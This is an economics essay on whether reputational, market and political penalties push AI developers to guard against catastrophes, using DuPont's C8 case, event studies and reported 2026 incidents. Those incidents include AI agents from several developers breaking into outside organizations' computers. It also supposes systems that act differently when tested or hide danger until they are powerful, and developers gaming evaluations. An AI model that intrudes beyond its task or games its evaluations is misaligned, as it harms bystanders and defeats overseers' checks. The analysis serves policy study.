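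These figures depend first on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes. A developer might have few everyday failures because it tests its products thoroughly, yet neglect precautions against rare catastrophes. Suppose that 60 percent of developers with few near misses also guard well against catastrophe. Near-miss records can then never make an observer more than 60 percent sure that such a developer is safe from catastrophe, however many years of them she collects. DuPont's care was similarly uneven. Before the 1984 meeting, it had set very low limits on its workers' exposure to C8, and managers heard at the meeting that exposure was within those limits. The memo about the meeting does not discuss safe limits for the people drinking the water. An inspector who looked only at conditions inside the plant might have judged the company very cautious.

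Some dangers may give no warning. Weil has proposed extra damages for near misses, but in *The limits of liability* (2024) he accepts that this would fail for risks that are unlikely to produce smaller accidents first. One example would be an AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage. Evaluations could also miss the danger if the system behaved differently when tested.

Observers also have to hear about the failures. If both developers in the example disclosed only a tenth of their near misses, the wait would rise from 3.3 years to 33. Unequal disclosure is worse. If the safer developer reported everything and the more dangerous one hid nine out of ten near misses, each would report one every ten years, and observers couldn't tell them apart by their records. If the dangerous developer hid 19 out of 20, it would appear safer, and customers who relied on the reports would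 choose it.

Outsiders have a better chance of finding failures in AI models than they had with C8, because millions of people can use a released model and researchers can test it without the developer's help. But a failure during training or in an unreleased model may be visible only to the developer's staff. The first important disclosure about C8 came from an employee of its supplier, 3M, who reported concerns to the regulator. 3M then announced that it would stop making C8, and the announcement helped the farmers' lawyer identify the chemical. No one at DuPont came forward, and one employee later said he had kept quiet to protect his family's income.

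Disclosure is unlikely if hiding a failure costs a company less than admitting it. Suppose that admitting a near miss would cost a developer $10 billion in lost trade, and that a hidden near miss would have a 10 percent chance of being discovered. If discovery would cost the same $10 billion, hiding the near miss has an expected cost of $1 billion. Disclosure would be less expensive only if the developer lost more than an additional $90 billion for the concealment when it was discovered. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, the additional loss would have to exceed $10 billion. In general, with a penalty S for the near miss and a probability q of discovery, the extra penalty for hiding it has to exceed S(1 − q)/q.

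A stronger reaction to near misses can backfire. If customers severely punish every reported failure but failures are still unlikely to be discovered, developers have more reason to conceal them as well as to prevent them. Shapira and Zingales make the same argument about fines for pollution, and prefer measures that get information out of companies, such as rewards for employees who report wrongdoing.

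A company can also avoid creating evidence of risk. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of C8 further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When tests showed exposure above the company's own safety guideline of one part per billion, DuPont raised the guideline to 150. After its own laboratory found unacceptable levels, it switched to an outside laboratory whose figures were half as high. A penalty for hiding known risks does little in such cases, because the company has avoided finding out or has changed what counts as a risk.

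AI developers could do much the same with evaluations. A developer that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones it expects to fail. If it knows in advance what an outside tester will ask, it can train the system to pass without fixing the underlying fault. In the earlier example, 15 clean runs were persuasive because a carelessly built system would usually have failed at least one of them. If the developer could cut that system's failure rate on the test to 2 percent while leaving the danger in place, the observer would learn nothing from even a thousand clean runs.

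## Harm to customers and harm to bystanders

Even if everyone hears of a failure and knows which company caused it, the company may lose little business. Customers leave when they expect a product to serve them worse, and harm to strangers does not by itself change that expectation. The reputational penalty can therefore be much smaller or much larger than the harm done.

Suppose an AI service costs a business $1,000 a year and is worth $1,300 to it, so the business gains $300 by subscribing. The service then leaks some records, and each customer now expects to lose $400 a year from further leaks. They all cancel, even if the first leak did only a few dollars' damage. Suppose instead that the service damages other people's property, doing $10,000 of harm for every customer. A customer who would give up $100 a year to avoid dealing with such a company still gains $200 by staying, so nobody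 cancels.

Customers are more likely to act on conscience when a rival is nearly as good. If switching would cost the customer only $50 a year, the same $100 worth of distaste is enough to make it switch. But competition also means the company loses less profit when a customer leaves. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that reputation protects customers less well when there are more firms or their products are more alike.

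### Measuring lost reputation with share prices

Economists usually estimate reputational penalties with an *event study*, which infers the cost of a failure from the company's share price. The method assumes that investors who hear bad news quickly work out what it will cost the company and change what they will pay for its shares. The researcher first estimates how the shares would have moved without the news, based on how they usually move with the market. The *abnormal return* is the difference between what happened and that estimate:

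abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

The constants a and b are estimated from the share's returns before the event. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent (a is zero and b is 1.2). The market rises 1 percent over the two days in which newspapers report a chemical spill, but the company's shares fall 3.8 percent. The abnormal return is −5 percent, a loss of $500 million. If fines, damages and cleanup will cost $300 million, the remaining $200 million is the estimated reputational penalty.

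That remainder can include losses that have nothing to do with trust. A factory that saved $20 million a year by dumping waste has to stop once regulators catch it. At 5 percent interest, the saving was worth $400 million to shareholders, so losing it lowers the share price even if every customer stays. A lost licence or stricter regulation has the same effect. An event study can also understate the penalty if investors heard rumours and sold their shares before newspapers reported the story.

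Share prices also move for many unrelated reasons, so a single event is weak evidence. If a company's shares typically move 2 percent a day relative to the market, they will move about 2.8 percent over two days, and a 1 percent fall could easily be chance. Averaged over 478 independent events, however, the typical error shrinks to about 0.13 percent (2.8 divided by the square root of 478), so an average fall of 1 percent would be very unlikely to be chance.

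### Recalls, air crashes, false accounts and pollution

Product recalls mainly concern danger to customers. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) found that shareholders lost substantially more from American drug and car recalls than it would cost to destroy or repair the products. Rival companies lost value too, which suggests that investors expected buyers to trust that type of product less, whoever made it. But when Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) reexamined the car recalls, they found little evidence that either the manufacturers or their rivals had lost value. They did not criticize the findings on drug recalls.

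*Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) separated air crashes by cause. When the airline was at fault, for example because of pilot error, its shares fell by more than higher insurance premiums could explain. When it was not at fault, its shares did not fall significantly. Both kinds of crash killed passengers, but only the first gave future passengers a reason to choose another airline.

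Companies that misreport their accounts face a much larger penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 American enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that began between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38 percent of their market value as the news came out. Part of that loss only corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated, so the researchers separated it from the rest. The table applies their average split to a company worth $1 billion.

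| Part of the loss | Share of the loss | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the inflated share price | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Fines and legal settlements | 8.8% | $33 million |
| Lost reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |

The reputational part was more than 7.5 times the legal part. False accounts deceive investors and others who do business with the company, who can respond directly by charging it more or refusing to deal with it. Karpoff and colleagues found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on informal promises, the kind that Klein and Leffler thought reputation had to enforce. But some of the estimated loss may be a response to bad management, since news of fraud can also reveal that managers ran the business badly.

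Pollution mostly hurts people who buy nothing from the polluter. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and found that violators' shares fell significantly, but only by about as much as the legal penalties cost. Companies with larger legal penalties also lost more value. The study measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report and compared them with the fines documented in 148 cases, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

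Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent data, share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant. But with fines known in only 148 cases, and the share movements assumed above, the analysis could have missed an average penalty of less than about half a percent of a company's value.

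Wehrly, in *CEJS Fellowship Summary*, explains why the size of the reputational penalty matters for policy. If a company is to bear all the harm it does, legal penalties have to cover whatever lost trade does not. For a spill that does $100 million of harm, a company that is always caught would have to face $30 million in legal penalties if it lost $70 million in trade, and the full $100 million if it lost none. Legal penalties may not reliably make up this difference. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, an earlier version of the pollution research, could explain very little of why some violators paid more than others.

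The contrast between fraud and pollution fits the idea that reputation protects customers and business partners better than bystanders, but the two offences differ in other ways. Fraud shows that someone at the company was dishonest, while a spill may be an accident at one plant. The airline study is better evidence about the mechanism because passengers were among the victims in both groups of crashes. The groups differed in whether future customers could learn something about their own risk from the crash.

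### Three kinds of AI failure

Trout divides AI accidents into *product accidents*, whose victims are the company's customers, and *non-product accidents*, whose victims are third parties. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that do more than $100 million of damage. A customer's minor loss from following a chatbot's bad advice is a small product accident, while a model's reproduction of an author's copyrighted work is a small non-product accident.

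Reputational penalties work best against faulty answers. Users encounter these errors often, reviewers publish error rates, and a dissatisfied customer can try another company's model the same day. Trout expects that a developer would gain a substantial competitive advantage if it stopped its models from making things up. Reputational penalties protect business customers less well, because these customers may struggle to foresee the effects of using a model throughout a large organization.

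How customers react to a cyberattack on a third party depends on how it happened. Suppose an AI agent working for a customer breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to. Even if the hospital never bought anything from the developer, other customers would have reason to worry about what the agent might do on their own networks, or whether they would be blamed for its actions. The developer could lose a lot of business. If a criminal had told the model to attack the hospital, an honest customer would learn much less about the risk of using the model. Trout's classification covers only accidents, so it leaves out this deliberate misuse, but the hospital is a bystander in both cases.

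Using an AI model to help design a virus that causes a pandemic would also be misuse. Many of the developer's customers might die, but cancelling their subscriptions would not have protected them, so customers are bystanders to this kind of harm too.

Customers also have little self-interested reason to choose a developer because it is safer. Suppose better safeguards at one developer would reduce the yearly chance of a pandemic by 1 in 10,000, and that the pandemic would kill one person in a hundred. At $13 million per statistical life, the safeguards would be worth $13 a year to each person, or $1.3 billion a year to 100 million customers. But a single customer cannot get this benefit by switching, because one subscription will not change the developer's decision. Each customer would do better to buy the most useful model and hope that others insist on the safeguards.

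Trout thinks developers neglect catastrophic risks in particular, and cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. When the question included biased AI decisions as an example of what the research covers, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". The survey only weakly supports his view, because the researchers gave opinions about priorities and did not report what companies spend.

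### Which AI harms companies tell investors about

Companies' reports to investors suggest which AI harms they expect to pay for. American law requires listed companies to disclose *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Companies have to disclose a danger to outsiders only if it could also hurt them financially.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these disclosures with harm that AI systems had already caused. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. An AI model sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of its work. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event, so the researchers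 could see whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet's reports before and after the incident warned of harmful AI content, so the researchers counted the risk as disclosed. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent, threatening their income. Neither of Alphabet's reports mentioned that type of risk.

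In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before or afterwards. Companies disclosed the risk behind 67 percent of *system failures*, such as security flaws and false answers, but only 2 percent of *social system harms*, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. They did not disclose the risk in 41 percent of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, compared with 78 percent of those that harmed society as a whole.

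The gap appears within individual companies, so differences between companies do not explain it. Before the incidents happened, Alphabet had disclosed the risk behind 66 percent of its own system failures and none of its social system harms. The figures for Microsoft were 60 percent and none, and for Meta 61 percent and 4 percent. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose the risk of a harm in their filings when someone can hold them to account for it. A person who suffers discrimination can complain, sue or stop using the service, but disinformation spreads its harm over so many people that hardly anyone has a claim.

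The 2 percent figure depends partly on how finely Allmendinger and colleagues divided the risks. When they used seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social system harms that went undisclosed fell from 98 to 58 percent. Under the broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as a warning about damage to the news media. They reasonably prefer the narrower categories because these are different harms.

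More importantly, the study measures what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them. An incident might have gone unmentioned because it cost nothing, because the cost was small for a company of Alphabet's size, or because the company failed to report a cost that mattered. Even a cost that appeared in a filing could have come from lawsuits, fines or lost customers, so the figures do not isolate reputational losses. The matched incidents also leave out companies that had not yet gone public. OpenAI, for example, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

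The 2 percent figure should not be applied to AI catastrophes. Most victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered pandemic would be bystanders, yet cyberattacks and weapons were among the risks companies disclosed more often. Only one company warned of them at the end of 2022, but 45 percent did by the third quarter of 2026. Companies evidently believe some harm to bystanders could hurt them too.

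But a warning takes little effort to write and does not show how large a loss the company expects. In a sample of incidents whose risk companies had disclosed, almost half of the valid matches rested on a general statement about the company's AI. Only about 1 percent of all incidents led a company to revise its warning to mention what had happened. The databases record only past harm and contain no AI catastrophe, so they cannot show how a company would report one.

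### Politics, staff, lenders and the press

Bystanders can hurt a company without being its customers. They can vote for stricter regulation or take their story to a newspaper, and the company's staff and lenders may refuse to work with it because of the harm. If these reactions are strong enough, it matters less that bystanders can't stop buying from the company.

The pollution studies test part of this argument. If investors had expected a violation to drive away staff, raise borrowing costs or bring costly new rules, share prices would have fallen by more than the legal penalties. On average, the drop was not measurably larger. But most violations are far smaller than a disaster, and the public may react very differently to an event that dominates the news for weeks.

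The strongest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident was close to a near miss and released little radiation, but Trout describes a public and regulatory backlash that damaged the American nuclear industry's profits and slowed its growth. Plant owners realized that they were "hostages of each other" and took more care, setting up an institute to inspect their plants and report on their safety. Trout considers the institute unusually effective.

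However, the whole industry bore the cost, and sharing it this way weakens each company's reason to prevent the first accident. If a backlash costs ten equal developers $500 billion in total, the careless one loses $50 billion and its rivals lose the other $450 billion. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

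Companies are sometimes penalized for harming bystanders. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year, though it blamed costs and competition. The state could act quickly because it was clear whose car was involved and Cruise needed permission to operate.

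Publicity sometimes works without a regulator. Allmendinger and colleagues point to research in which injuries at American mines fell after companies had to include safety records in their financial reports. AI companies also narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit made those gaps public. Neither result is purely about bystanders, because miners work for the company and buyers also benefit from a more accurate system. The press can help only if it finds out what happened, which took decades in DuPont's case.

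Staff could do more damage by leaving an AI developer than by leaving an oil company, because so much of the developer's value lies in their expertise. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned. They used their power to support the head of the company, and many owned shares that could lose value if its business suffered. Staff who worry about the public may act differently, but their financial interests can discourage them.

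Lenders have less reason to act for bystanders because they mainly want the company to repay them. If a company loses no customers and pays no damages after a spill, its lenders' money is as safe as before. If the spill leads to a large lawsuit, they may charge more for the next loan. Lenders therefore tend to add to a penalty that someone else has started.

These reactions would probably be strongest after a catastrophe. If investigators traced a pandemic to one developer's model, customers might leave in disgust, staff might resign and a government might close the company. The fact that the victims were not customers would then matter little, but the loss ceiling would still apply. Customers' indifference to harm done to others matters more when the developer decides how much care to take, and after smaller harms that never become a political issue.

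## How customers and investors responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four large developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers. If the same faults could lead to a far more harmful attack, these incidents were near misses. They offer a rare chance to see whether customers and investors penalize a developer before a catastrophe.

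Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, detected an intrusion in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents were responsible. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three unnamed organizations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also lists a breach by Meta's Muse model and three by Google's Gemini. The Gemini breaches happened in May, but Google disclosed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal made inquiries. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns.

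These incidents gave customers only weak reasons to leave. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models caused some of the most serious incidents, including the Hugging Face hack, so customers learned little about the products they were already using. Most of the leading developers also admitted similar failures within about two months. A customer who left OpenAI over the hack would have found that Anthropic and Google had broken into outsiders' computers too. Distrust might therefore have reduced overall spending on AI instead of moving customers between developers.

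### OpenAI's revenue

Press reports seem to show that OpenAI's revenue collapsed soon after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The figures are *annualized*, meaning they project recent sales over a full year.

| Date in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Sales through cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| August | over $40 billion | counted in full |
| September | nearly $70 billion | counted in full |
| September | almost $50 billion | OpenAI's usual method |
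| End of November | $50 billion | OpenAI's usual method |

OpenAI's annualized revenue appeared to fall 29 percent, from $70 billion to $50 billion, only because of a difference in accounting (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

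OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue in September was almost $50 billion by its usual method, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The August figure was also a restatement, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, so it is not comparable with November's.

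On comparable figures, sales stopped growing in October and November. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 3 December, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the main cause was the weak debut of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. November's figure was nearly 20 percent below the company's internal outlook, so the outlook must have been about $62 billion.

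The timing also makes the July hack an unlikely cause of the stall in OpenAI's sales, which didn't begin until October. OpenAI's growth sped up in the third quarter, helped by the launch of GPT-6 in September, and the company says its annualized revenue from business customers doubled. Those customers probably had the most reason to worry about security. Anthropic's annualized revenue kept growing after its own disclosure, from $65 billion in July to about $81 billion at the end of October, according to a broker's estimate cited by *Anthropic Aktie*. The two companies disclosed their breaches within ten days of each other, but only OpenAI's sales stalled.

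A company can suffer a reputational penalty even while its revenue rises. If OpenAI would have reached $55 billion in September without the hack, for example, distrust cost it 9 percent of its potential sales. Business customers may also take months to leave. OpenAI's measure includes revenue from active subscriptions, so a customer who decided in August not to renew could stay in the figures until the subscription ended.

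The incidents could also have contributed to the stall by leading OpenAI not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. OpenAI might have sold more in the autumn with the new model. But any sales it lost this way would have resulted from its own decision to reduce a risk, so they would not be evidence that customers trusted the company less.

### Demand for Anthropic's shares

Investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in November, although the company had given them 93 pages of risk factors. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* quotes a warning in the filing about "existential risks to humanity". It also cites a Bloomberg report that orders exceeded $500 billion, about six times the $81 billion of shares initially on sale.

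The orders overstate how much investors wanted to own, because investors who expect to receive only a fraction of what they ask for have a reason to ask for more. Heavy demand also doesn't show that they ignored the risk, since the price may already have reflected it. Suppose a company earns $75 billion a year. At 5 percent interest, it is worth $1.5 trillion if it is in no danger of collapse. If investors see a 1 percent chance each year that it will lose everything, they divide its profits by roughly 0.06 instead of 0.05 and value it at $1.25 trillion. They might order six times the available shares at that price even though they had fully accounted for the danger.

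### The share price on 24 and 30 November

On 24 November Anthropic's shares fell 6.6 percent, while the broad Nasdaq Composite index fell 1.4 percent, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Fell Again* (2026). Almost four hours before trading opened, Axios had published Mills's report on fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. More than two dozen sources described internal debates and said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

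Investors had other reasons to sell that day. Anthropic's shares had fallen on every trading day since the listing, including 23 November, when most AI shares rose sharply. Late that evening a filing showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, Daniela Amodei, had each sold more than $280 million of shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* also cites high valuations, the cost of data centres and competition from cheaper models. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) concludes that the cause was not immediately clear.

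The size of the unexplained fall depends on the comparison. If Anthropic's shares normally move one for one with the Nasdaq Composite, the unexplained fall was 5.2 percent, or about $78 billion of a $1.5 trillion company. If they normally move twice as much as the index, it was 3.8 percent, or $57 billion. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported early in the day that Anthropic was down 9 percent and that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, were down 8 percent. Compared with those two companies, Anthropic's unexplained fall was only about one percentage point, or $15 billion.

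That last comparison could understate the report's effect. If the staff's fears led investors to expect slower AI development, they would also expect CoreWeave and Nebius to lose business, and those companies' shares would fall too. Even then, the fall in Anthropic's shares might not be a reputational penalty, because investors could trust the company as much as before but expect it to release fewer products.

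Anthropic's shares rose about 16 percent on 30 November, to $106.45. That day, the company announced that it would delay *pretraining* (the first main stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei described the delay as a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it. If investors bought the shares because of the delay, they were rewarding caution.

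But Anthropic also joined an MSCI global share index as of the same day's close, so funds that copy the index had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the shares had already risen about 11 percent in the previous session and more than 3 percent before the market opened on the 30th. Joining an index doesn't always raise a company's share price, so there is no standard effect to subtract from the rise. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

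The delay may not have been entirely new to investors either. Anthropic's spokesperson had told Axios, for its 24 November report, that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. If this was the same delay, some investors could have acted on it six days earlier.

### What a proper event study would need

An event study uses a company's earlier returns to estimate how its shares normally move. By the morning of 24 November, Anthropic had only three closing prices, which give two daily returns. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so there would be no way to tell how wrong the estimate might be. The July incidents are even harder to study this way because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares by then.

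Researchers could look at other listed companies instead. Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded when they disclosed their breaches. Shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, could serve as an indirect measure of how investors reacted to the Hugging Face hack. They fell by as much as 10 percent after the December revenue report, so they respond to news about OpenAI. But these companies own much else. If OpenAI made up a quarter of SoftBank's value, a 4 percent fall in what investors thought OpenAI was worth would lower SoftBank's shares by only 1 percent.

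Precise timing would help separate the effects of different news. Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December. That night they rose to $125.25 after Nasdaq announced that it would add them to the Nasdaq 100, then fell as low as $115.11 after the report on OpenAI's revenue. Comparing daily closing prices would have mixed the effects of the two. For 30 November, a researcher could compare prices in the minutes before and after Anthropic announced the delay, since index funds tend to do much of their buying near the close.

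Anthropic's shares also move so much that only a very large penalty would stand out. Suppose they typically move 7 percent a day relative to the market, roughly as they did in their first weeks. By the usual standard, a move has to be about twice that size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A one-day fall would therefore have to exceed 14 percent, or $210 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The fall on 24 November was well within the normal range. The rise on 30 November was just outside it, but the index purchases could explain that.

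Investors could take a near miss seriously without causing a fall close to 14 percent. Suppose an incident leads them to double their estimate of the yearly chance that a developer will lose everything, from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Using the earlier method, they would divide its profits by 0.052 instead of 0.051, which lowers the company's value by about 2 percent. A researcher would need about 49 independent events to detect an average effect that small in shares as volatile as Anthropic's. Raising the estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent would lower the company's value by 15 percent, which would be easier to detect.

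Records of individual customers would be better evidence than share prices of whether customers lost trust. A researcher could compare renewals before and after July at banks and hospitals, which have strict security requirements, with renewals at businesses that have less to protect. If banks and hospitals left at a higher rate than the other businesses only after the hack, distrust would be a more plausible explanation than a disappointing model.

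### Wider evidence on AI risk and share prices

Studies that cover many companies avoid some of these problems. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used software to sort 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025 into recurring topics, then matched the topics to seven categories of risk. She measured how each American company's share price moved when coverage of a category unexpectedly increased, and tested whether the most exposed companies earned different returns from the least exposed. A consistent difference would suggest that investors demand compensation for bearing that risk.

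Misinformation was the only category that passed the test reliably. The shares most exposed to news in that category earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least exposed, after adjustment for standard influences on returns. But the peaks in coverage came mainly from stories about AI policy, such as the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen suggests that investors were responding to uncertainty about regulation. Even this result is therefore weak evidence of how they regard false information itself.

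Shen's study does not settle whether investors penalize developers for dangerous failures. She could not test the category covering the safety and failures of AI systems because it produced no usable measure, and her data end before the 2026 incidents. She also examines whether investors demand extra return for bearing a risk, whereas an event study measures how share prices react to an incident. Investors can protect themselves against one company's failure by owning shares in many others, so they may demand no extra return for that risk. They could still mark down the company's shares after a breach because they expected it to earn less.

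Research by Jiang and colleagues, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risks involved. This fits the idea that share prices already reflect known dangers, so investors learn less when one materializes. If so, Anthropic's long list of risks could dampen the response to a future incident even if investors had taken the list seriously.

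Companies that disclose risks may also differ in other ways. For example, they may be larger, so the same incident matters less to them. A warning also becomes less informative when every company gives it. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12 to 72 percent. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies that warned of attacks were more likely to suffer them later. That link weakened after American regulators issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to give such warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

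### Whether markets ignored a warning

The evidence that investors ignored a warning comes mostly from how they reacted to other news. Within hours of the news that OpenAI's revenue was about $12 billion a year below its internal outlook, shares in the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 6 percent and Nasdaq 100 futures fell by 2.6 percent, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. By contrast, two months after the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI was seeking a valuation far above its March valuation.

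Investors may instead have judged correctly that the breaches would cost the developers little. The known victims were a handful of organizations, and the developers' customers kept buying. OpenAI shelved a model and adopted new safety requirements that could slow later releases, which gave investors some reason to think similar breaches were less likely. The incidents may even have helped sales by showing what the models could do. A system that can break into a network could also help the network's owner find its weak points, and by December OpenAI was preparing to launch models customized for cybersecurity.

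It is less clear that the developers responded adequately. Mills's sources said that researchers had not found technical ways to control the most advanced models, and some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. These sources know more about the unreleased models than outside investors do. But they spoke anonymously, and worried employees may be more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

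The revenue figures make a mass departure of customers unlikely, but the share prices are too noisy to rule out a smaller penalty. Even a correct market response would not show that the public was safe, because share prices reflect only what the owners could lose. If the yearly risk that doubled in the earlier example was the risk of a $15 trillion catastrophe, the 2 percent fall in the value of a $1.5 trillion developer would equal only about a tenth of the extra expected harm to the public.

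## What executives, investors and governments stand to lose

The loss ceiling is the most a company's owners can lose together, but some of the people and institutions that decide how much care the company takes have far less at stake. Others, such as a pension fund with shares in every large business or a government with an economy to protect, could lose far more than the company is worth.

### Executives and founders

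Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 10 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $150 billion at the listing price, according to The Paypers (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million shares for each founder, or about $20 billion at that price. The count includes stock options and some shares the company has promised but not yet handed over.

Owning a large stake does not by itself make a founder more careful than other shareholders. In the earlier example, a precaution cost a $1.5 trillion company $20 billion a year and saved its owners $7.5 billion in expected losses. A founder with 1.3 percent of the shares would bear $260 million of the cost and avoid about $98 million of the expected losses. A shareholder who considers only the value of their shares will reject the precaution, however many they own.

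Other personal interests can make people more or less willing to take risks. Dario and Daniela Amodei would keep the money from their November share sales if Anthropic collapsed. An employee with stock options gains whenever the share price rises, but loses nothing from a further fall once the options are worthless. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder with $20 billion in shares would therefore personally lose about $4 billion in a collapse, but would keep only a fifth of any gain from taking a risk.

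An executive whom the public blames for a catastrophe will probably never run a large company again, but one who delays a product while a rival takes the market may lose the job sooner. Blame also threatens careers less if the harm takes decades to appear, as it did at DuPont.

Executives can be sued personally, and companies usually buy directors-and-officers insurance to protect them. Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse this cover because of an internal safety report. That would give executives a reason to act on such reports, but also to discourage staff from writing them.

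### Whether fear of death is enough

Some people argue that nobody needs a financial reason to prevent human extinction, because it would also kill the people who build AI. They have a point about dangers that executives take seriously. A founder who believed that a release had a one-in-five chance of killing him and his children would probably not go ahead for any amount of money.

Most executives would survive most catastrophes, however. A pandemic that killed one person in a hundred would give an executive roughly a 1 percent chance of dying, or less if he could afford to isolate himself. An attack on a payments system could do trillions of dollars of damage without endangering his life.

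A founder who wants to survive may still take too much risk if they underestimate the danger. Trout cites research that technology founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, and argues that venture capital rewards these traits. He also expects a version of the *winner's curse*. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest may be the one that most underestimates the risk. Companies can learn from experience to correct such mistakes when accidents are frequent, but not when the risk is a catastrophe.

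Even founders who care only about the public could cause a disaster if they act independently. Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each founder who could release it has a 90 percent chance of recognizing this. With one founder, the chance of a mistaken release is 10 percent. With ten founders who judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*, and Trout applies the term to AI developers. The true figure could be lower, because founders who have the same information and assumptions would more often make the same mistakes.

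A founder who estimates the risk of extinction accurately could still choose a risk that is terrible for everyone else. Suppose releasing a model now instead of in six months would raise the value of his shares by $500 million, of which he would keep $100 million after his charitable pledge. Suppose also that he values his life at $10 billion, meaning he would pay $10 million to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If he thinks only of himself, he will release the model as long as this adds less than 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction ($100 million divided by $10 billion). With eight billion people alive, an increase of 1 percentage point means 80 million expected deaths.

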